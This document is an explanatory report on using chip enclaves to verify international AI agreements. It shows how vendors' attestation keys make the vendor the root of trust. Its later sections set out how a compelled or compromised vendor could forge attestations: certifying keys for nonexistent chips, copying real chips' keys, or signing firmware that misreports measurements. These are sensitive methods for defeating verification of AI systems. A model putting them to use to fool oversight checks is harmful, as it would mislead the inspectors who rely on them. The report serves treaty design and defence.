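# Dependence on Chip Vendors as the Root of Trust in AI Verification Between States

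## Why checks on a rival's AI would rest on the chip maker's word

AI verification between states means one country checking another's AI systems, normally to find out whether both are keeping to an agreement. So far it exists in proposals and a few small trials. One of the main proposals is to run the checks inside an *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. An enclave can issue a signed report of the software running in it, and an inspector can check the signature remotely. Trusting that signature means trusting certain keys and low-level software controlled by the chip's *vendor*, the company behind it. The vendor might be Nvidia, Intel or AMD in the United States, or one of their Chinese competitors, and it is subject to the laws of its own country.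 If that country is a party to the agreement, the other party has to take the word of a company that its rival can pressure.

### Two secrets and one test

States would want to check a rival's AI for much the same reason they wanted checks in arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would be better off if both showed restraint, but neither will do so unless it can see whether the other is cheating. The paper gives the Chemical Weapons Convention as a case where states would not agree until verification had been solved, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention went ahead without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. AI could easily resemble the chemical case, since a state that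 secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a lot by it. Diplomacy has not yet reached the question of verification. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

An inspector needs a more concrete requirement to check, such as this one from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025): before anyone deploys a frontier model on a large scale, it must undergo specific tests of how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Here, the *host state* is the country whose model is tested, and the *inspecting state* is the country that relies on the result.

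The host state cannot simply hand over the model, because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file has the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that a developer could lose a massive capital investment, intellectual property, and capabilities with both military and civilian uses.

The inspecting state cannot give the host state the test either. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a leaked test to an exam where a student has seen the questions beforehand, which makes a perfect score meaningless. The problem is worse between states, because the host could deliberately train its model to pass. Questions about weapons would also reveal some of what the inspecting state knows.

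OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its owners do not want to share. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, every earlier evaluation of a proprietary model required either the developer to send its model to the evaluator or the evaluator to send its questions to the developer. If the two were rival states, both would probably refuse.

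### What the enclave does, and what it takes on trust

Suppose the inspecting state has 500 secret questions about dangerous pathogens. The two governments first agree on a short program that both can read. The program will put the questions to the model, grade the answers and release a score. The host state then starts it in an enclave on a server in its own data centre.

As the server starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different string. The hash of the loaded software is called its *measurement*. The chip puts the measurements into a report and signs it. This signed statement of what the hardware is and what software it has loaded is called an *attestation*. The report also includes a random number that the inspecting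 state has just sent, so that the host state cannot pass off an old report as a new one. It also includes a new encryption key made inside the enclave, so that the inspecting state's connection ends there and not on another machine.

The chip signs the hash with its *device key*, a secret unique to that chip. A signature from an unknown key is worthless because, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an inspector would learn only that some key had signed the hash. The vendor therefore signs a certificate for the device key, and further signatures link that certificate to a root key that the vendor holds. This series of signatures is the *certificate chain*, which Intel, AMD and Nvidia each arrange differently. The inspecting state follows the chain to the root key, compares the measurements with the ones it gets by building the same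 software itself, and sends its questions only if everything matches. The host state makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

Inside the enclave, the chip encrypts memory with a temporary key, so the host state's engineers would see gibberish if they read the memory out. The program runs and produces a signed score, say 12 out of 500, which can come with a hash of the model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that an inspector could compare this hash with that of the model the developer deploys, since testing the wrong model would be useless. If all has gone well, neither side has seen the other's secret.

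The *root of trust* is the component or key that every other check depends on and that an inspector has to accept without further proof. In this example, it is the vendor's root key, and nothing above that key certifies it. Gloria Z notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports about any software without owning the chip. A report that passes every signature check but is false is a *forged attestation*.

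The vendor also controls the firmware, the lowest layers of software, which run beneath the operating system. The chip accepts only versions signed with the vendor's *firmware signing key*. The code is closed, so the inspecting state cannot rebuild it from source as it did with the agreed program. Trask and colleagues call trust in the vendor here unavoidable, but they give two reasons for less concern. The firmware's version number feeds into the key that signs the report, so an inspector can refuse any version that is too old. The firmware is also the same for every user, so a cloud operator cannot use it to single out one victim. These are good protections against a dishonest operator, but they do much less against a dishonest vendor, who decides what goes into each version.

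A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is harmless. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), attestation alone cannot guarantee that an enclave has no vulnerabilities or *backdoors* (deliberately hidden ways to bypass a product's security). Opening up the chip is not much help either. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, or to prove that the chip destroyed in the laboratory was identical to the one in the data centre. The NCSC, Switzerland's national cyber security agency, likewise concludes that in practice ordinary users of enclaves have to trust the hardware supplier.

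### Trials among friends

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial of this approach in 2024, in which the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the American AI company Anthropic and OpenMined ran an evaluation in an enclave. They used an Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip, with AMD's enclave technology on Microsoft's cloud, and Nvidia and Microsoft supplied the services that checked the attestations. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing, reviewing and approving the evaluation.

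So the mechanism works and is quick. But the pilot could not show whether it would still work against a party that wanted to cheat, because there was nothing to steal and the parties were not rivals. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic as a voluntary collaboration.

Two years later, Google DeepMind allowed tests on a model that was actually proprietary, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested it on prompts that no model had ever processed, from a benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private set. The tests again used an Nvidia H100, this time with an Intel processor on Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the shortcuts: Google's own services signed and verified the attestation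 report, and some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped carry out the check. Partners can accept that, but a rival state would conclude that Google was checking itself.

Governments are interested nonetheless. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined on evaluations where the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. It gives national security as one possible reason for the confidentiality.

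### When the vendor's government has a side

Cloud customers who accept enclaves assume that the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer won't collude. Trask and colleagues point out that cheating is still possible with an enclave, but only if the two work together. A hospital that rents servers for its patient records can accept that risk because the manufacturer is roughly neutral between the hospital and the operator. Intel, for example, sells chips to the operator, the hospital is in effect a customer too, and Intel has no obvious reason to help one spy on the other.

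Treaty checks face a different adversary from commercial cloud checks. Gloria Z contrasts a cloud operator cutting corners for commercial reasons with a nation state that may have leverage over vendors and an enormous capacity for intelligence work. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips. To cheat a cloud customer, the operator and the chip vendor would have to collude, each taking a risk for the other's benefit. A state that controls the data centre and is also the vendor's *home government*, meaning the government with legal power over it, might only have to give an order. The harm a home government could do depends on whether it is the one checking or the one being checked.

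If the chip maker's home government is also the host state, the danger is a false pass. For example, if China inspected an American model on Nvidia hardware, Washington would have no need to steal the model, but it might want an attestation that the agreed test ran on the agreed model when the test had run on a tamer one or not at all. It might also want to see China's questions early, since a model prepared for them could pass falsely too.

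If the United States instead inspects a Chinese model on the same hardware, Washington no longer wants a false pass, and the risks fall on China as the host state. A backdoor could leak the model's weights, or a pass could be reported as a failure. The vendor could also refuse service, for instance by revoking the certificates of Chinese-owned chips, and an honest Chinese data centre could then no longer prove anything. Stealing the weights is probably hardest, because a large model's weights are a lot of data to smuggle out and the host state runs the building and can watch the cables, whereas faking a failure or revoking a certificate takes very little effort.

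Harack and colleagues expect that under some agreements, each state would both check others and be checked. The choice of chips then determines which risks from the vendor each state bears.

| Chips used for the tests | What the United States has to fear | What China has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| American chips for both models | Little | A false pass for the American model; theft, a false failure or refusal of service for its own |
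| Chinese chips for both models | A false pass for the Chinese model; theft, a false failure or refusal of service for its own | Little |
| Each model on its host state's chips | A false pass for the Chinese model | A false pass for the American model |
| Each model on the inspecting state's chips | Theft, a false failure or refusal of service | Theft, a false failure or refusal of service |

If both sides use one country's chips, the other country bears nearly all of the risk. Using chips from both countries spreads the risk more evenly, which may make a deal easier to sign, but it does not reduce the total risk.

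Using a vendor from a third state helps, because neither party starts with legal power over it. For example, if India and China checked each other's models on American chips, the United States would be the third state. But either party may put pressure on the vendor or its government through trade, an alliance or an agent on the vendor's staff, and any of the harms above could result, depending on which party has more influence. The third government may also have plans of its own.

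Adding vendors helps with this problem only if they fall under different governments. According to Gloria Z, relying exclusively on vendors headquartered in the same country would likely be unacceptable in a treaty. Both trials used only American vendors. The 2024 pilot used AMD and Nvidia, and the 2026 one used Intel and Nvidia.

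## How Intel, AMD and Nvidia make, hold and certify attestation keys

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose chips were used in the trials, all build a unique secret into each chip and certify a key that depends on it. They differ in whether they could compute a chip's keys themselves. A vendor that could do so would be able to forge signatures that nobody could tell from the chip's own. A vendor that couldn't would have to certify a new key, leaving a second certificate that someone might notice.

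Intel, AMD and Nvidia each certify their own chips, sign the firmware for them, publish the measurements that count as good, and decide when to revoke a chip or a firmware version. A different organisation could do each of these jobs.

### Intel

Intel has two enclave technologies. SGX protects a single program, and the newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. TDX still uses SGX enclaves to sign its attestations.

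The security company CENSUS tested TDX together with an Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud. According to its report, *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), each Intel processor has two secrets in its fuses, tiny switches that the factory can set only once. Intel keeps a copy of one secret, the Root Provisioning Key, in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. Intel does not keep the other, the Root Seal Key. A key shared by all processors of the same design encrypts both secrets in the fuses.

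Intel says on a support page that it generates Root Seal Keys at random, burns them into the fuses and then removes all traces of them from its systems. Intel was responding to someone who had no way to validate this, and it offered only its own assurance.

When a virtual machine requests an attestation, an Intel program called the quoting enclave derives an attestation key from the Root Seal Key and signs the attestation with it. If Intel really did delete the Root Seal Key, it can't compute this attestation key.

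Another Intel enclave on the same machine signs the attestation key with a Platform Certification Key, or PCK. Documentation from enclaive, which sells enclave software, describes this enclave as a local certificate authority. One of Intel's certificate authorities certifies the PCK, and Intel's root key certifies that authority.

It is harder to establish whether Intel can compute the PCK. CENSUS writes that only Intel has access to the private half, but that can't be quite right, since the enclave on the machine needs it to sign. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that the PCK is derived from both root keys, so Intel could not compute it if Intel no longer has the Root Seal Key. *Key Derivation*, a page in an online guide to enclaves, says instead that Intel uses its stored copies of the Root Provisioning Key to derive the same keys as the chip, and so recognises requests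 from real Intel processors. heise online notes that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the Root Provisioning Key, so outsiders rely on old material. A cautious inspecting state would assume that Intel can compute the PCK and could use it to certify an attestation key of its choosing.

### AMD

AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. A small separate processor inside the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, signs attestation reports with a key called the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key). This key depends on both a secret unique to the chip and the versions of the firmware it is running (Powell, 2022, *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*).

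Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the version gets into the key. The chip treats the secret in its fuses, called the seed, as the secret for version 255, the highest possible. It then hashes the seed once for each step down. If H is the hash function and s(v) is the secret for version v, then:

s(255) = seed, and s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

The secret for version 10 is therefore the seed hashed 245 times, and the secret for version 11 is the seed hashed 244 times. Firmware at version 11 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 10, but firmware at version 10 can't compute the secret for version 11 because nobody knows how to reverse the hash. The chip repeats this procedure for the bootloader, the enclave firmware and the microcode (the processor's own internal instructions), each of which has its own version number. As a result, an attacker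 who breaks into old firmware can't sign as if the machine were up to date. This protection works only while the seed stays secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips using software alone.

An inspector gets the chip's certificate from AMD's Key Distribution System. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the inspector sends a web request with the chip's identity number and firmware versions, and the system creates the certificate on request without storing it. An intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, signs the certificate and is itself certified by the AMD Root Key. Most processor generations have their own root, whose certificate lasts 25 years. Customers can also request certificates for firmware that AMD has not yet released.

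AMD does not state this explicitly, but it almost certainly keeps each chip's seed, or something equivalent, and computes the chip's public key when someone requests a certificate. The certificate contains that key, but the request doesn't, and the chip takes no part in the exchange, so AMD must either have the key already or be able to compute it. For the Milan generation, the permitted version numbers allow 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, or about 537 million, each with its own key. Storing them all would take at least 25 gigabytes per chip. With the seed, AMD could compute the private key as easily as the public one.

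AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative signing key that belongs to a cloud company rather than a chip. AMD's own system supplies the secret material for the key, so AMD has access to the secret. The key's certificate names the cloud company, whereas a VCEK certificate identifies the chip, so an inspecting state that wants to know which machine it is dealing with should insist on a VCEK.

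### Nvidia

Nvidia publishes less about how its GPUs do this. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to piece together how the H100's confidential mode works from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also have a confidential mode, but some details may have changed since Hopper, the H100's generation.

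Each Nvidia GPU leaves the factory with a Device Identity Key burned into its fuses, and only a security processor called SEC2 can read the key. Gloria Z describes this identity as the source of a separate attestation key, which signs the GPU's attestation reports. A chain of Nvidia certificates connects the GPU's identity to an Nvidia root.

Gu and colleagues could not establish for certain which part of the GPU produces the report. Nvidia named one processor in a talk and a different one in its patents. They don't consider the uncertainty a security problem, since users have to trust both processors anyway, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm about where the key is used.

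It is also unclear whether the factory generates the Device Identity Key and writes it into the chip, or the chip generates the key internally. The account by Gu and colleagues fits both. If the factory generates it, the key exists outside the chip at least briefly, and an inspecting state would want to know what happened to any copies.

| | Intel (TDX) | AMD (SEV-SNP) | Nvidia (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
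| Secret in the fuses | Root Provisioning Key and Root Seal Key | Seed for the VCEK | Device Identity Key |
| Who generates it | Intel, for both keys | Unclear | Unclear |
| Does the vendor keep a copy? | Of the Root Provisioning Key; Intel denies keeping the Root Seal Key | Almost certainly, or an equivalent | Unclear |
| Certificate chain, from the root down | Intel root, PCK authority, PCK, attestation key | AMD Root Key, AMD SEV Key, VCEK | Nvidia root, intermediates, device identity, attestation key |
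| How reports identify vendor firmware | Hash of the TDX module, plus version status | Version numbers | Hashes of firmware and settings |
| How the vendor revokes | Revocation lists and lists of outdated versions | Revocation lists and higher minimum versions | Online status of each certificate |
| Online services for the verifier | Provisioning Certification Service; Trust Authority is optional | Key Distribution System | Certificate status and reference measurements; Remote Attestation Service is optional |

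### Firmware, good measurements and revocation

AMD's Secure Processor starts from permanent code inside the chip, and that code authenticates the next layer of firmware before running it. On the H100, a security processor checks Nvidia's signatures before it launches the firmware that controls the GPU. Intel signs both the quoting enclave and the TDX module, the software that isolates the protected virtual machines from the rest of the server.

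An inspector can sometimes check a measurement of the vendor's software by rebuilding the software, as with the agreed evaluation program. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from public source code and got the expected hash. But it found no way to do the same for the TDX module, so it could only compare the module's hash with a value supplied by someone else.

AMD's reports don't allow even that comparison, because they identify AMD's firmware by version number. The inspector can learn that the Secure Processor is running version 11, for example, but has to trust AMD about what version 11 contains. Nvidia publishes a signed list of good measurements with each release of the GPU's driver and built-in firmware. The inspector can compare the hashes with the list, but Nvidia wrote both the firmware and the list.

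Revocation is necessary because researchers regularly find flaws in enclaves, and inspectors must be kept from trusting the broken versions. But it also lets a vendor push firmware onto a machine, because if the vendor declares the current version unsafe, the host state has to install whatever the vendor signs next or fail its inspections.

The three companies differ in how much contact with the vendor a revocation check requires. Intel's Provisioning Certification Service supplies certificates, revocation lists and information about which firmware versions are up to date. A data centre can store copies, and Intel designed the system so that a verifier can run a check without contacting Intel at the time. AMD also publishes its revocation lists for download, and a server can store its own certificates and supply them on request. Nvidia runs a service that gives the status of a device's certificate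 in real time, according to the company's *API Documentation*.

Under a treaty, two states could each download the same revocation list, compare their copies and agree which one to use for the next month. But when an inspector asks Nvidia about a single GPU, the company may learn which machine is under inspection and when, and it could change its answer from one minute to the next.

The technology does not require one company to do all these jobs. The internet standards that Nvidia follows treat certifying devices and publishing good measurements as separate roles. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company fills both roles for its networking products. A standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, allows several organisations to certify the same device's identity, each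 with its own root.

Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor for network cards, has extra slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. But Nvidia does not support third-party attestation certificates for the separate security chips that serve as roots of trust in some of its equipment (Nvidia, 2026). Even where an outside body could certify a chip, it would first need evidence that the key was inside a genuine chip, and the obvious evidence is the vendor's certificate. The vendor would also still write the firmware that guards the key.

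### Where the vendors keep their signing keys

A state deciding how far to trust a vendor would want to know where the signing keys are kept, who can use them and whether anyone independent has checked. AMD's specification mentions that its Key Distribution System includes HSMs, but doesn't give their location, the number of people needed to authorise a signature or the results of any audit.

Intel has a support page for customers who could not determine where, when and how it generates its root and PCK certificates. The page refers them to two sections of another document. *Key Derivation* adds that Intel creates the Root Provisioning Keys in an HSM at a secure offline facility, but this account is second-hand and doesn't say where the facility is.

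Nvidia discloses more about one of its products, a tray of network switches. According to Nvidia (2026), an internal service manages the root key, and the key below it is at the company's headquarters. Each manufacturing facility has its own key, which directly certifies the devices made there.

The page doesn't cover whether Nvidia does the same for its GPUs. If so, the keys that can declare a chip genuine are spread over several factories, which may well be in different countries. A government with power over one of those factories, or over the people who work there, might then get at a certifying key without any legal power over Nvidia's headquarters.

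### Why a GPU brings in another vendor

Large AI models run mainly on GPUs. Gu and colleagues explain that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 GPU needs a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The model and the inspector's questions pass through that virtual machine on their way to the GPU, so the processor has to keep them secret too.

The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but, as CENSUS points out, not the driver, which is the software on the processor's side that loads the firmware and sets up the encrypted connection. A malicious driver could tamper with that connection while the GPU's measurements still looked correct. The inspector therefore needs both the GPU's attestation and a processor attestation that covers the driver.

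Intel vouches for its processor and Nvidia for its GPU. Neither company has special knowledge of what is happening inside the other's chip, so the two are not a check on each other. A false report from either is enough to ruin the evaluation.

Intel's Trust Authority service can combine the two checks. It verifies the Intel report, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service and includes Nvidia's result in its own signed response. This is convenient for a business, but a state that relied on it would be accepting the vendors' results for checks it could partly do itself.

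### One report from start to finish

CENSUS could not get the combined service to work on Google's cloud, so it linked the two checks by hand. With the inspecting state in the role of CENSUS's client, the procedure goes like this:

1. The inspecting state's computer picks a random number and sends it to the protected virtual machine in the host state's data centre.
2. Software in the virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and a certificate for them. It asks for an attestation and supplies the random number and a hash of the certificate, which will appear in the report.
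3. The Intel processor produces a report with measurements of the TDX module, the virtual machine's initial contents and the software that it has loaded since. At this stage, only the same machine can verify the report.
4. The quoting enclave turns the report into a form that outsiders can check, which Intel calls a quote, and signs it with the attestation key. The reply includes the certificates that lead up to Intel's root.
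5. The inspecting state starts from its own copy of Intel's root certificate and checks each signature down to the attestation key. It looks for revoked certificates, and then uses the attestation key to check the signature on the quote.
6. It compares the measurements with the values that it expects. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent and that the hash matches the certificate it received.
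7. The inspecting state opens an encrypted connection to the virtual machine using that certificate. The software there picks a new random number, confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in a development mode, and obtains the GPU's own signed report.
8. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service examines the report and returns a signed verdict. The inspecting state checks Nvidia's signature and applies its own policy to the contents. As listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, these include the random number, the status of the certificates behind the reference measurements and an overall pass or fail.

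The inspecting state sends its questions only after this. Steps 3 and 4 are simpler with an AMD processor, because the Secure Processor produces the report and signs it directly with the VCEK.

CENSUS could not check everything in step 6 independently. It matched one measurement of the loaded software exactly and could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's initial firmware with a Google tool, although part of that firmware's source code was closed. It did not calculate another software measurement in advance because that measurement varies too much between runs.

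The GPU check also depends on the processor check. In step 7 the software in the virtual machine, not the inspecting state, supplies the random number for the GPU, so only Intel's attestation of that software gives the inspecting state reason to believe that the GPU's report is new. The last signature the inspecting state checks is Nvidia's, on Nvidia's verdict about its own chip. The state could instead examine the GPU's report directly with Nvidia's open-source verification program, but that program still gets the certificate status and the good measurements from Nvidia.

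## How a compelled or compromised vendor could make a false attestation pass

A false report can pass every step of that procedure. Valid signatures show that somebody used the right keys, and the inspecting state infers from them that a genuine chip measured the software correctly. A vendor could make that inference wrong by certifying a key that isn't in any genuine chip, by using a copy of a real chip's key, or by signing firmware that misreports what it measures.

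Engineers who build on enclaves usually leave this risk aside. For example, *Kettle* (2026), a system for proving which source code went into a program, lists AMD, Intel and their signing keys as trusted. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the attestation protocol prevents a spy agency and a manufacturer from producing valid attestations together.

A home government might order the vendor to help a false attestation pass, if its laws allow that. An intruder or a bribed employee might also help one pass without management's knowledge. A vendor whose key was stolen has some reason to look for forgeries and warn people, but one acting under orders would keep quiet.

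In the examples below, China is inspecting an American model on Nvidia GPUs, and the United States wants a false pass.

### A certificate for a chip that doesn't exist

A vendor's certificate authority can sign any public key its operators give it. Normally the key comes from a new chip. If the operators instead supply a key made on an ordinary computer, they certify a fictitious chip, and whoever holds the matching private key can sign forged attestations in its name. The agreed program might still run on a genuine Intel processor, but it would send China's questions to the fictitious GPU. American engineers could read the questions and return harmless answers for the program to grade.

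*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a fake enclave doesn't necessarily let anyone read the memory of a genuine enclave that is already running. China would reveal the questions it sent to the fake chip, but not those it had sent to real ones.

A single insider at the vendor could certify a false key if one operator can use the signing key alone. A well-run authority would require several operators to act together, and someone in the data centre would also have to use the false key. One fictitious chip can corrupt a whole evaluation, so the forgers wouldn't need to tamper with any other customer's machines.

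China receives the forged certificate with the report and can keep it as evidence. It looks like any other certificate, but nobody can present the chip it names for inspection. A more careful forger would use a real chip's identity number, so that chip would have two certificates with different keys. An inspector who had the real chip sign something would then find that its key didn't match the certificate from the evaluation.

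### A copy of a real chip's key

A vendor that has a real chip's secret, as AMD almost certainly does, can make a false attestation pass without certifying anything new. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that vendors generally know either the attestation key or the secret it is derived from, although Intel denies this about its own chips.

The forged report names a real chip that didn't sign it, but it carries that chip's own certificate and exactly the signature the chip would have produced. One person with access to the stored secrets could be enough to forge it, and would only have to act once. An order compelling the vendor to forge a report could apply to a single chip.

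The vendor's internal logs may show that someone retrieved the secret, but China can't see them. Its best chance of detecting the copy is to catch a contradiction, such as a new report from a GPU that inspectors can see is powered off. Surprise visits could help inspectors catch one, but a host state that knew they were in the building would stop using the copy.

Copied keys could also hurt an honest host state. If the United States were inspecting a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware, it could use a copy of a Chinese-owned chip's key to sign a failing score and show that score to other governments. China could not prove that its chip hadn't signed it.

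Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial chips, so a host state may be able to copy a key without the vendor's help. Discovering a forged attestation therefore wouldn't prove that the vendor was involved.

### Firmware that reports the wrong measurements

A vendor could sign a special version of the firmware that reports the expected hash whatever software is running. The report would then be false even though the chip, the key and the certificate were all genuine. China would believe it was testing the agreed model with the agreed program when the machine was running something else.

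On an AMD processor, the special firmware would only need to carry the usual version number. Hashes of the firmware offer limited protection. Baker and colleagues explain that firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own faults, much as a sabotaged compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) can hide the sabotage. They expect attestation to catch cruder attempts. To catch more sophisticated ones, they suggest taking chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally needing to check only the part of the firmware that runs first.

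This forgery probably needs the most people. Someone who knows the firmware well has to write the change, and someone has to get it signed, either by deceiving the reviewers or with their help. But the vendor can give the changed firmware to the host state to install on one machine, without sending it to all its customers.

That file is the best evidence any of these forgeries would leave. It carries a signature that only the vendor's key could make, so if a copy reached a foreign laboratory, the vendor would have to admit either to sabotage or to losing the key. The host state would try to prevent this by reinstalling the ordinary firmware before an inspection.

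### What a physical check would find

Suppose an agreement also requires the United States to report what all its large AI data centres are doing. The United States declares 10,000 GPUs, but 100 of them don't exist. An ordinary computer holds the keys for those 100 and signs reports that they are doing permitted work, while 100 real GPUs train a secret model somewhere else.

That would be a serious violation. Gloria Z roughly calculates that 1% of 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

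Chinese inspectors choose 300 of the declared GPUs at random and ask to see them. For each one, they find the chip, send it a new random number and confirm that the certified key signed the reply. Each choice has a 99% chance of landing on a real GPU, so the chance of finding at least one fictitious GPU is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The exact figure is slightly higher because the inspectors wouldn't check the same GPU twice. A 95% chance of being caught would deter most governments, since a certificate for a chip that isn't there would be hard to explain.

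The chance of detection falls quickly for smaller frauds. With 10 fictitious GPUs, the same 300 checks would find at least one about 26% of the time, and with a single fictitious GPU the chance is 3%. Inspectors would have to check 9,500 GPUs for a 95% chance of finding that one. For a single evaluation, it would be better for them to ask to see the GPU that signed the report.

Now suppose that the vendor has instead copied the keys of 100 real chips. All 10,000 GPUs are in their racks, and each one signs correctly when an inspector asks. The chance that a check finds nothing wrong is therefore 1, not 0.99, and the chance that 300 checks find a forgery is:

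1 − 1^300 = 0

Checking all 10,000 wouldn't help either, because after the inspectors leave, the 100 GPUs can train the secret model while the copied keys sign reports of permitted work. To catch this, inspectors would need evidence that doesn't come from the keys, such as the data centre's power use or network traffic.

If 100 GPUs have misreporting firmware, the sampling might work, but only if the inspectors could read the firmware out of each chip without that firmware's help and before the host state could replace it. Their 300 checks would then again have a 95% chance of success.

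### When companies have lost control of signing

There is no public record of a vendor forging an attestation to deceive another state. But companies have lost control of keys and signing systems with similar functions to those used for attestation.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and used its servers to issue at least 531 false ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the investigation carried out for the Dutch government. The intruder reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem. On 28 August somebody published a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked. Attackers had been using it for weeks to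 intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar's signing keys were in an HSM, but an intruder who controlled the servers while the keys were active could sign false certificates without extracting them. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and DigiNotar could provide almost no records of when they had done so. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which were on the same servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule out further false certificates that matched genuine ones down to the serial number.

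So nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to reject every certificate DigiNotar had issued. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that the Dutch government also withdrew its trust and that the company went bankrupt that September. If a chip vendor had a similar break-in, an inspecting state might have to reject every chip the vendor had certified, and the checks would stop.

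The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report, describes how a hacking group linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that give people access to their email. In May and June 2023 the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

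The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alert it had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft then found that the tokens had valid signatures but hadn't come from its own identity system. It pursued 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The board called the company's security culture inadequate. A vendor might therefore honestly assure an inspecting state that its keys were safe when they had already been stolen.

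The closest precedent for copying a chip's key is a 2011 theft from RSA, which the security industry links to the same group. RSA's SecurID tokens generated login codes for tens of millions of people, and the thieves took the secret keys that produced them. A token whose key they had would have kept working normally, so its owner would have seen nothing wrong.

Nvidia's loss in 2022 was less serious. The extortion group Lapsus$ stole company data and published some of it, including two certificates for signing software, which criminals then used to sign malware (ITPro, *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, 2022). The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers (HotHardware, *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*).

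These certificates authenticated Windows software, so the theft isn't evidence that anyone has Nvidia's attestation keys. But the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) counted only 8 to 10 known members of Lapsus$ and found no sign of a state behind them, and a large intelligence agency could presumably mount a more capable attack.

In 2023 attackers stole firmware keys from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published them after nobody paid a $4 million ransom (Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023)). Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counts firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Boot Guard, a feature of Intel processors, checks a computer's firmware before running it, and anyone with the leaked keys can sign altered firmware that passes the check.

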